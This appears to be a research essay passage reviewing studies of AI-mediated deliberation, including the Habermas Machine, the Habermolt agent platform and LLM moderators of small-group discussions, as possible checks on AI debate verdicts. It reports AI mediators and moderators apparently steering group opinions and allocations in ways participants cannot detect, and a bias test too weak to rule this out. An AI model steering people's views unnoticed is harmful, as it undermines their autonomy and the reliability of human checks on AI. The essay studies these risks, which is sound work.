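The reward model learned from people's rankings, so if people favour longer statements for their length alone, it may score them higher too. Debaters that learn from judges' decisions could likewise learn to write longer arguments. A debate and a mediated panel can therefore share an error even if their models are unrelated, because both sets of models learned what people approve of.

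The researchers also asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements on nine qualities. These raters found the AI statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the amateurs' statements, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements were polarising, included the minority's view, or summarised the opinions fairly, which is the quality that matters most for a reference standard. The abstract says participants rated the AI statements as more "unbiased", but the outside raters' judgments support this only in the sense that the AI statements seemed less like one person's opinion.

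Some of the approval may have come from people's beliefs about algorithms. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to Science, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as its ranking method and model tuning. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same statements, but telling half the participants that a person wrote them and the other half that an AI did. If people endorsed the statements more when they thought an AI wrote them, the ratings would partly measure trust in machines. People would then also be less likely to object to a biased statement from an AI than to the same text from a person.

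### Effects of the election and the critiques

In three further sets of experiments, 1,692 participants in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds. Some of these experiments were ablations, in which the researchers removed either the drafting model's extra training or the simulated election to measure how much each contributed. They also tested the system on 12 topics kept out of its training data. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement. This means groups liked the statements mainly because the system wrote many drafts and picked the ones their members would probably like, so strong endorsement mostly shows that the system predicts approval well.

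The explainer *Habermas Machine* reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which members chose among statements from four versions of the system. The full version won the first round. Its statement mostly opposed compulsory voting and proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. A version without the simulated election won the second round, with only minor changes to the text. One participant dropped out partway through and still disagreed with the rest.

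A single session can't show how often the drafting model adds its own ideas. Offering a new compromise may be good mediation, but this one came from the model, and a debater with similar training might propose it too. If an AI debate on compulsory voting ended in "no" because a debater had proposed such alternatives, this group's statement would seem to confirm the verdict independently, even though the same idea had produced both the statement and the verdict.

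The critiques give participants some control over the text. In the three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the one that had first won 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have done so just because the revised statement came later, or because they had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 participants in 50 groups. All of them wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some generated by a system that had received the critiques and some by one that hadn't. They preferred the statements that drew on the critiques, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for length.

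This is good evidence that the system uses what people write and that they like the result, but it doesn't show whether the wording or the substance improved. For example, a member who objects that statement B ignores 16-year-olds who pay tax may be satisfied by an added sentence that acknowledges them, even if the recommendation stays the same. At the end of the rounds, participants said two-thirds of the time that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may have found the statement a better-written version of what they already thought.

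### Fifteen minutes a question

Each person spends about 15 minutes on a question, so 500 people spend 125 hours in total. At an illustrative £15 an hour, paying them costs £1,875, plus recruitment and software. America in One Room, a weekend event, cost roughly $64,000 per proposal. If the two methods measured the same thing, a researcher could use the cheaper one to check dozens of debate verdicts for the price of one proposal there.

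Members of America in One Room had only around ten minutes of small-group time per proposal, so discussion time alone doesn't distinguish it from the Habermas Machine's sessions. But they also had a briefing booklet, expert panels and face-to-face argument. Participants in the Habermas Machine's sessions start by writing down what they already think, without a briefing or expert testimony. Even the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran with 200 people demographically representative of the United Kingdom worked this way, leaving out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such events normally include. The assembly covered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, and endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments.

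The system doesn't check facts, and the researchers warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. For example, in a session on the voting age, the group would learn how many young Austrians vote only if a member mentioned it and the drafting model kept it in the statement.

The Habermas Machine only partly meets the conditions for considered judgment. It exposes people to some opposing reasons in condensed form, but gives them very little time and no new information beyond what the members and the drafting model supply. It is therefore better to treat it as a different procedure from extended deliberation than as a cheaper version of it. Its makers partly accept this. At a public event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), the political philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system helps people reach agreement through reasoning or only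 combines views they already hold. Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses some of what happens face to face, such as emotional cues and bonds between participants.

Critics object to calling the procedure deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, describes people sitting in separate pods and interacting only with a machine. He argues that people learn about each other's values through the friction of disagreeing with one another. He also notes that the study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the procedure "deliberation without citizens" because participants never argue with each other. They add that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal of deliberation.

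Much of this criticism concerns democracy, and a check on AI debate doesn't need everything the critics find lacking. For example, a panel that scores a verdict on the voting age doesn't need to make its members like each other more. The lack of argument is more serious. In a conversation, someone who says that 16-year-olds are too immature to vote may have to explain why the same isn't true of many 30-year-olds. In a session with the Habermas Machine, that objection reaches the person only if another member writes it down and the drafting model includes it, and even then nobody has to answer it. All reasons pass through one system, so if the system tends to leave out a certain kind of reason, it will do so in every group.

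Other criticisms have less bearing on this use. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that a language model generated the questions and so set the political agenda, but a panel checking a debate takes its question from the debate. His objection that the design overvalues agreement is stronger here, because a reference standard has to record disagreement faithfully. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik discuss this study and two others on citizens' attitudes in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary that Science published alongside the study. They argue that preventing democratic decline "requires an equal focus on political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites" (quoted in The New World's *Critical mass*). This limits how much the Habermas Machine can be expected to do for democracy, but it doesn't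 affect whether a panel's judgment is a good standard for judging a verdict.

A researcher could add a balanced booklet, a day of expert hearings and a random sample of the public. These would bring a mediated panel much closer to considered judgment, but the panel would also cost much more. Tessler and colleagues say that real-world users should embed the system in a larger process with carefully selected participants.

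### Fairness and larger groups

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues respond to some of the criticism. They agree that without personal contact the procedure does little to build trust or empathy, but they also see a benefit, since people who write privately have less reason to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwelcome pressure to adopt a view. This is evidence against open pressure, but someone gradually won over by a well-written draft wouldn't necessarily have felt pressured.

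Tessler and colleagues examine the fairness of each part of the system separately. The vote count is the easiest to defend, since it is an explicit rule that gives each member equal weight and can be changed by designers, for example to give minorities more weight. A chatbot that just writes a summary has no such rule to inspect. The reward model is harder to defend, because it may mispredict the preferences of people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English. Anyone whose preferences it predicts badly in effect loses part of their vote in the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and having the system ask questions when its predictions are uncertain.

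The largest gap is that the system Tessler and colleagues tested did nothing, beyond barring exact duplicates, to make sure the drafting model's 16 candidates covered a range of views. Fair voting can't select a position that appears in none of the drafts. If the model never writes that working 16-year-olds have a claim to vote, that argument can't win either election. It can enter the text only if a member raises it in a critique and the model includes it in a revision.

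The experiments used groups of up to five people, small enough for human mediators to compete with the AI. Language models can now read thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues doubt that the same procedure would work well at that scale. Statements optimised for endorsement by very many people might be short and bland. It would also be hard to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody had expressed. One remedy they mention is to have AI systems criticise the statement or debate it. That would be circular if the statement were itself being used to check an AI debate.

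The remedy they find most promising is to work in layers. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system finds a statement for each table, then combines the tables in ten clusters of ten, and finally combines the clusters. People can read the statements at every level and see where a view dropped out. But majority voting in layers can eliminate minority views. If six of the ten people at every table prefer the same statement, it wins at all 100 tables, and the alternative that 400 people preferred never reaches the next level.

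A researcher checking a debate would do better to run 200 separate groups of five and count the members' private positions than to produce one statement from 1,000 people, because this preserves the spread of opinion. The groups would still share a mediator and its bias.

### Agents that deliberate for absent users

A more recent system removes people from most of the process. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views and then joins deliberations on its own. In each deliberation, it writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements and can propose one itself. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. Users can inspect and correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them.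 At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and none was best at both representing the participating agents and giving policymakers something to act on. This fits the concern about bland statements. The test was small, with ten deliberations and two AI models as judges.

Their results on diversity matter more for contamination. They measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Opinions were more varied when agents interviewed the user on the topic first, averaging 0.649, than when agents wrote from their notes alone, averaging 0.745. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models,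 wrote opinions that were just as similar to one another, at 0.747. Longer notes on a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Low and colleagues think the models' own tendencies may be replacing the information the agents have about their users. They had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who complete such an interview may differ from other users. But if Low and colleagues are right, a panel of 54 such agents on the voting age would mostly reflect what language models tend to write about it, and a researcher could learn little about what 54 people think from the panel's agreement with an AI debate.

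## How opinions moved after the Habermas Machine, and whether it moved them

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own positions before and after each session. On average, groups were less divided afterward. Before using such a panel to check an AI debate, a researcher would need to know whether the mediator caused that change and whether it favoured one answer.

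### Group agreement

The researchers measured division using group agreement, the gap between the percentages of members on the two sides of a question. If 80% of a group agree that the voting age should be 16 and 20% disagree, group agreement is 60 points. It is 0 for an even split and 100 for a unanimous group. Neutral members count towards the total but belong to neither side.

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of experiments. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, with similar increases in the other two.

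An average rise of 8 points is fairly small. In groups of five, it could come from one person in 25 switching from the minority to the majority, which adds 40 points in that person's group, or from two people in 25 moving from neutral to the larger side, which adds 20 points each. Participants also reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds, and a move closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%.

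The index ignores direction. A group split 4 to 1 in favour of letting 16-year-olds vote gets the same score if it later splits 4 to 1 against. The index also ignores how strongly people hold their views. Because participants gave their second rating at the end of the same session, the results can't show whether the changes lasted. At America in One Room, the shifts in participants' policy views had largely disappeared ten months later.

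### Reading opinions without a mediator

Members learn from group statements what the others think, and that information alone might bring people together. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement didn't rise (the estimated change was -0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly -2.5 to 1.5), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

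This is the best evidence that the mediation changed people's views. It is weaker than a randomised comparison because the researchers recruited these groups separately. The groups also skipped the critique phase and had less to read. Four opinions of average length total about 260 words, while two rounds of four group statements total about 1,000, if the statements were as long as those in the comparison with human mediators. Members may also feel expected to agree with a text written as their group's shared view. The contrast is therefore evidence that the whole procedure had an effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of what the AI system wrote.

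In the experiment with human mediators, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement, according to an exploratory analysis that the researchers treat as suggestive. That experiment had no critique phase, so critiques don't seem to be necessary for convergence. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may bring people together, whoever does it. However, members had also read the AI system's statement in those rounds, so the human's statement may not have caused all of the convergence. Groups that preferred the amateur mediator's statement may also have been easier to unite.

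Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also gave final ratings that depended more on the initial ratings of the rest of their group. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground lets people shift their perspective. The shift could also cause the endorsement, since someone already coming round to the group's view will probably like its statement more.

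If mediation caused the convergence, the mediator steered people, because it changed what they concluded. But this steering need not favour one answer overall. It may pull one group towards "yes" and another towards "no", and over many groups most of these shifts will cancel out.

Some of the movement in opinion will not cancel out, because groups tend to move towards their own majority. About 77% of the rounds in the main experiments began with some disagreement. Depending on the set of experiments, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. If 60% of the public favours votes at 16 and nobody is neutral, about 68% of randomly drawn groups of five will have a majority in favour. Support would therefore rise to 68% if everyone adopted their group's majority view. It would rise by only about 1 point if one minority member switched in a fifth of the divided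 groups, which is closer to the measured effect. A shift that small would rarely change how a panel's result compares with a debate verdict.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The larger risk is a shift in the same direction across all groups. Tessler and colleagues could check for such a shift in their virtual citizens' assembly, held in April and May 2023, because every group discussed the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 participants to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Group agreement rose, as it had in the other experiments.

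On five of the nine questions, the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in one direction across the groups. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with each position.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
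| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum, where the changes in ratings would remain significant after correcting for testing nine questions. Tessler and colleagues describe the evidence for the other three as more marginal. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not significant. Views on Brexit did not change.

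The pull towards majorities is too weak to explain the largest of these shifts. An 8-point rise in group agreement could add at most about 8 points to one side's share, and only if everyone who moved had been neutral and had joined that side, but support for reducing the prison population rose by 15 points. Something common to the groups probably changed people's opinions. It could have been the arguments for fewer prisoners, if people who had rarely thought about prisons found them convincing. It could also have been the mediator, since one AI system wrote the statements for every group.

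The article describes no control group that answered the same nine questions without the machine. News events during those weeks, or having to think about a question for 15 minutes, could also have contributed to the shift in opinions. The 372 people who read one another's opinions can't serve as that control, because the researchers used those groups to measure convergence within groups, not movement towards a particular answer.

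Four of the five shifts are in a direction usually considered left-leaning in Britain, and the one on national pride is not. A left-leaning mediator could produce this pattern, but so could deliberation without AI. At America in One Room, opinion also became more sympathetic to immigrants. But support for a $15 minimum wage fell there, while support for a higher minimum wage rose in the British assembly. The two countries and proposals differ enough to explain this. Another possible reason is that the American participants had read a briefing and questioned experts, who could have pointed out the policy's drawbacks, while the British participants had only their group's opinions and the machine's drafts.

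### Measuring the position of a text

To find out whether the AI system had a slant, Tessler and colleagues measured where a statement fell between "yes" and "no" on a question. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each question, they embedded a plain "yes" sentence, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.", and the matching "no" sentence. The line between these two embeddings is the position axis, and a text's position score is the point on this line closest to its embedding.

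In symbols, let **a** be the embedding of the "yes" sentence, **n** that of the "no" sentence and **x** that of the text. With the scale set so that "no" scores 0 and "yes" scores 1, the position score is

(**x** − **n**) · (**a** − **n**) / |**a** − **n**|²

The calculation discards everything about the text that doesn't lie along this line.

The scores partly capture people's positions. The scores of participants' written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings the same people had given beforehand, which leaves about 59% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The group statements mostly looked like compromises, since 96% of them scored within the range of their group's opinions. This is a lenient standard for a divided group, because a range from a firm "no" to a firm "yes" includes almost any statement.

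The minority weights of 0.29 for first statements and 0.36 for revised ones come from these scores. The researchers modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores, with weights that add up to 1, and summed the minority's weights. Suppose the majority's opinions on the voting age average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.2. A first statement would score about 0.63 and a revised one about 0.58, so the critiques moved the text only slightly towards the minority.

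The revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group, while members' own ratings shifted towards the majority on average. Anyone who treated the final statement as a record of the group's final opinions would therefore have misread which way those opinions had moved.

The explainer *Habermas Machine* calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc". In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues agree that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often consists of new ideas and framings that a mixture of the initial opinions can't represent. For example, in the session on compulsory voting, the machine added a proposal to raise turnout by other means. The position axis would count this as a mild "no" and wouldn't show that no participant had suggested it.

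### The bias test

For the assembly, Tessler and colleagues calculated how often the statements shown to a group fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether groups that saw more such statements moved further towards agreeing. The estimated slope of 0.11 (standard error 0.07) was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). They concluded that this was evidence against the model's bias having driven the shifts. In the summary at the front of the article, they state more strongly that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

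The data don't support the stronger claim. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about -0.03 to 0.25, so the data fit both a harmless mediator and a quite influential one. If both quantities are proportions, a slope of 0.25 means that a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" would move 25 percentage points further than a group whose statements all leaned the other way, which is larger than any shift in the table.

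The test also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. With this standard error, a true slope of 0.11 would give a significant result only about 35% of the time. The true slope would have to be about 0.2 for an 80% chance. Errors in the position scores make detection even harder, because random error in an explanatory variable tends to pull the estimated slope towards zero.

A similar test in the main experiments asked whether people moved towards the majority because more of the statements they saw were on its side. The slope was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, so the 95% interval is about -0.08 to 0.20. The researchers again found no relationship but can't rule out a sizeable one. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say more cautiously that the bias analysis "revealed no statistical relationship".

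The design depends on some groups seeing statements that are more slanted than those other groups see. More participants would narrow the intervals but would not change this. Suppose that in every group the machine's statements leaned equally towards having fewer prisoners. The groups would then have roughly the same slant score on that question, so comparing them could not show what the slant had done. That would leave only comparisons between the nine questions. A uniform lean is the kind that matters most for a check on AI debate, because it doesn't average out over groups.

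The position score also can't detect omissions or framing. For example, two statements could both recommend keeping the voting age at 18 for now and holding a trial in local elections. One might explain that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, while the other discusses only adolescent brain development. They could have the same position score, but readers of the second wouldn't see the main argument for change. If the debaters also gave too much weight to brain development, the panel and the debate would share an error, and the bias test wouldn't detect it.

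Measuring coverage would reveal some of these omissions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scores how well a summary represents each individual opinion behind it. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. They could then compare how well each model's summary represented people who thought they held a minority view and how well it represented everyone else. Applying this score to the Habermas Machine would show whether a member's point about taxpaying apprentices had survived, but it would not flag an argument that nobody in the group had raised.

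The assembly's result also may not hold for a newer mediator. Chooi and colleagues cite research in which language models seemed more politically moderate before their developers trained them further for general use. A mediator built from a current chatbot could therefore have a stronger political lean than the Habermas Machine, and its developers would have to test it separately.

### Which output to compare with a verdict

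A mediated panel produces a group statement and private ratings, which also show the share of members on each side. The statement and the ratings can support different conclusions about the same debate.

The group statement is the least suitable because it expresses common ground, which Tessler and colleagues define as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. That falls short of considered judgment. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews criticism of the Habermas Machine and identifies a related theme, that endorsement is not enough to measure the quality of deliberation and that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said.

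Participants reported preferring the final group statement to their own original opinion in 66.6% of rounds, but reported no change of view in 60.3%. In at least 27% of rounds, therefore, they preferred the machine's wording while reporting that their view had not changed. They may have accepted arguments or qualifications that were not part of their own reasons, and a researcher who reads the statement as the group's reasoning would attribute these to them.

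A statement might also win approval by being vague. Supporters and opponents of votes at 16 could both accept that "young people deserve a stronger voice". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the public data and suggests that vagueness didn't help much. It measures ambiguity by how much readers disagree about what a text implies in concrete cases. If *p* is the average probability that readers judge a case to be consistent with the text, the disagreement on that case is 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.64 when *p* is 80%, and 1 when *p* is 50%. A text's ambiguity is its average disagreement over many cases.

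Dong and colleagues scored roughly 70 of the machine's statements on each of eight topics, using only groups that began with members on both sides. Fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer statements and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little. The researchers had expected vaguer statements to attract wider support, but vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents.

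This gives some reassurance that the high endorsement ratings didn't come mainly from empty wording, but the readers in the study were AI simulations. In a separate test on university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated at 0.48 with human readers' scores, which Dong and colleagues call moderate. They didn't check the scores for the machine's statements against human readers or adjust for the statements' length. Their analysis concerns agreement with the texts and doesn't test whether the texts leaned towards one side. Michiel Bakker, one of Dong's co-authors, also co-led the original study.

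A researcher who wants a written output could avoid AI drafting by publishing a selection of the members' own opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used data from the virtual citizens' assembly to compare rules for choosing which opinions to display. Ranking by engagement generally represented fewer participants, with more repetition, than rules designed to give each sizeable subgroup an opinion it approves of, but it did better when there was room for only one opinion. Publishing a selection preserves disagreement and includes only reasons that people gave, though it would not undo any effect the mediator had already had on them.

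Private ratings are better than any text for scoring a debate verdict, partly because they show how strongly people hold their views. The share of members on each side is easier to compare with a "yes" or "no" verdict, but it hides the neutral members and can exaggerate small movements. A move from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" changes the share as much as a move from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

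If the machine steered participants, their ratings after the session would still reflect it, but researchers can limit the damage by comparing the debate verdict with ratings from both before and after. On prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, a majority of the assembly agreed with the position both times, so a verdict in favour would match the assembly's view whether or not the machine had influenced it. On asylum and national pride, support rose from below half to above half. A verdict in favour of easier entry for asylum seekers would therefore match the assembly's view only after the session. Even then, 51% were in favour, with a margin of error of about 7 points for a sample of 200. To count that match as support for the verdict, researchers would have to trust that the machine's influence had not produced the majority.

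## AI as moderator of a live discussion and as guide before it

Participants in the Habermas Machine's sessions never talked to each other, so the system could influence them only through its drafts. A moderator in a live discussion has more ways to influence participants, because it chooses when to speak, whom to address, which proposal to repeat and when to suggest that the group has agreed. Spada and Vreeland's classroom experiment showed that human moderators can change a vote this way. Recent experiments have put language models in the same role, and one asked people to settle a question of value with real money.

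### A real budget for nine charities

In November 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind asked groups of three strangers to help divide $7,200 among nine charities, whose causes ranged from women's rights to cleaner oceans. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, report two studies with 879 participants (846 different people, because a few took part twice). Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. A round ran as follows:

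1. Each member privately divided a budget among the three charities.
2. The group discussed the split by text chat for five minutes.
3. Each member privately divided the budget again.

Groups whose members ended up closer together had more influence on the real donation, and the researchers told participants so. Members therefore had reason both to agree and to care about the result.

Study 1 compared three AI models as moderators: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each of the 68 groups (204 participants in total) had one round with each model, in random order. All three models received the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The study included no rounds without a moderator.

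Study 2, with 675 participants in 225 groups, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two moderating strategies against having no moderator. The summarising moderator recapped members' views and pointed out common ground, but was told not to suggest allocations. The principles-based moderator was told to look for six problems, such as one member staying quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and to speak only when it detected one.

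The main outcome was consensus, which the researchers measured with Krippendorff's alpha (α), a standard statistic for agreement. Alpha is 1 when all members give identical allocations and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The consensus score is 25 + 75α, with negative scores counted as 0. The table gives averages per group and round for Study 2.

| Measure | No moderator | Summarising | Principles-based |
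|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the moderator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in members' message counts) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

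Discussion brought members much closer together in every condition, and neither moderator added significantly to that. Even without a moderator, the median group finished with identical allocations, which left little room for further convergence. Participants still preferred the moderated rounds to the unmoderated one (p < 0.001). Those who had said beforehand that the outcome mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer having no moderator.

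### Which allocations moved

Groups can reach the same level of consensus on different allocations. Parisi and colleagues found that the Global Fund for Women's final allocation was 5.5 percentage points lower under the principles-based moderator than in unmoderated groups, and 3.8 points lower under the summarising one. An equal split would give each charity 33%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share. Both moderators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

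The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They chose the sample size to detect changes in consensus, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons. Nine charities and two strategies make 18 comparisons, so one result below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be unsurprising even if the moderators had no effect. The strict Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003. The drop for the women's fund is still significant at that level (p < 0.001).

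A more serious problem is that members who have just settled on a split don't give independent answers. Each group discussed the women's fund only once, which leaves about 75 groups per condition. If the test treated the members' answers as independent, it may have understated the standard error by a factor of up to √3. At that maximum, a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06.

The two drops are not independent evidence either, because both are measured against the same unmoderated groups. If those groups happened to contain more supporters of the women's fund, both moderators would appear to have steered against it. Measuring how far each person moved from their first allocation would remove much of this doubt, and the researchers collected the data to do it.

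The other shift they single out is weaker evidence. Groups moderated by Gemini in Study 1 gave relatively more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than all-human groups did. But Study 1 had no all-human groups, so the comparison presumably uses those from Study 2, and only about 23 of the Gemini-moderated groups discussed this charity.

Transcripts suggest how a moderator could steer a group without stating an opinion. Parisi and colleagues noticed that the models often repeated members' proposed splits, which can turn one person's unusual suggestion into everyone's starting point. Charities whose allocations varied most between people also tended to shift most. In one Study 1 conversation, Gemini moderated a choice between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member suggested 40, 40 and 20, and another had given the orphans nothing but was willing to change. When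 the first member said that 50 for each animal charity would be fine too, Gemini asked the whole group to confirm that split. It also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a symbolic amount for the orphans, and nobody did. The members favoured animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result without a moderator.

In another conversation, GPT-5 mini went further and offered three splits before anyone had proposed one. It labelled one of them "urgent need", and a member picked it. If a model with the same habits moderated a panel on the voting age, it might open with three options and call one of them "cautious".

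Repetition alone doesn't explain why the women's fund lost money on average. A moderator that repeats unusual proposals will sometimes repeat a very generous one. For the average to fall, either most of the unusual proposals must have been low or the moderator must have been more likely to repeat the low ones.

The difference matters for a check on AI debate. If summarising itself gives extra weight to unusual proposals, a human moderator who summarised would probably cause the same drop, and AI debaters need not share that bias. If instead the model tends to rate women's causes lower, a debater built on the same model may do so too, and the steering would be contamination. Parisi and colleagues used no human moderators in either study, partly because professionals rarely moderate five-minute meetings, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

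The incentive to agree may also have made groups easier to steer. Anyone who wants a quick agreement has a reason to accept whichever split the moderator has just read out, a reason that members of a deliberative poll don't have.

### Felt and measured inclusion

Participants who preferred an AI moderator often said that it had made the discussion more inclusive. This was the second most common reason for preferring either type of moderator. It was mentioned 90 times for the summarising moderator, behind the structure it gave the discussion, and 106 times for the principles-based moderator, behind its useful questions. However, members' message counts varied about as much with a moderator as without one, so measured participation didn't become more equal. With a moderator, the three members together also sent about one fewer message per round.

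Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The evidence for the feeling is weaker than the phrase implies, because it comes from comments in which people explained a preference. When participants rated each round separately, they felt no more heard with a moderator than without one. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants reported greater trust in the process, but they list no survey question about trust. Message counts are a rough measure too, because someone can write little and still decide the outcome.

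The moderator's share of the text is easier to interpret. In Study 2, the summarising moderator wrote 59% of the words in the average discussion. In Study 1, the share was 65% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 82% for Gemini and 85% for GPT-5 mini. Participants preferred the two wordier models to Haiku, although they wrote slightly more messages when Haiku moderated. With only three models, the link between wordiness and preference may be a coincidence. But a developer who chose a moderator by participants' ratings could end up with one that writes most of what the panel reads.

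Participants' approval therefore isn't enough to show that a panel is free of contamination. Members see only one discussion and can't know how their group would have divided the money without the moderator. Even honest, attentive members can't detect an average shift of 5.5 points from within a single group, because detecting it requires comparing many moderated groups with many unmoderated ones. The favourable exit survey about moderators at America in One Room has the same limitation.

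### Scattered information

Because there is no correct way to split the charity budget, the results can't show whether the moderators made the groups' decisions better or worse. Experimenters can test this with a hidden-profile task, in which they distribute facts among the members of a group so that each member's own facts favour a wrong option and only the combined facts reveal the right one. Groups usually do badly because they spend their time on what everyone already knows.

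In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But each member received only some of the facts, and on those the runner-up led by 3 to 1 or 3 to 2. The researchers randomly assigned the groups to have no moderator, a single written reminder to share information, an untrained human moderator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as moderator. Neither kind of moderator had any facts about the cities.

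Groups with the AI moderator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unmoderated groups did, and about two and a half more than groups with a human moderator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-moderated groups, compared with 47% of groups with a human moderator and 39% of those without one. The AI moderator probably drew out more facts because it called on people by name more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% of human moderators' messages. Some participants found being called on helpful, while others felt singled out, and groups rated the AI moderator as more distracting than the human one.

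The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. Groups chose the best city 23% of the time with an AI moderator, 30% with a human one and 31% with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Unmentioned facts were only part of the problem, because 63% of the groups with an AI moderator would have chosen the best city if they had added up the good and bad facts that came out in their own discussions. Members seem to have given more weight to facts about the runner-up, which they had all favoured at the start, than to facts about the other cities.

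Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, obtained a better result with a more elaborate moderator. In their experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. Every ten seconds, the software checked the chat for new messages. If there were any, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help:

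- a summary of the discussion;
- a nudge to someone who had said little;
- a devil's advocate message arguing for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling too quickly.

If the best score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message. In some groups everyone saw it, while in others each member had a private AI assistant. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 unmoderated groups (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with each kind of AI help. Groups with a shared moderator also revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. Private assistance did not clearly increase the number of these facts revealed, but it reduced repetition of what everyone already knew. Members' shares of the words written were as unequal as in unmoderated groups.

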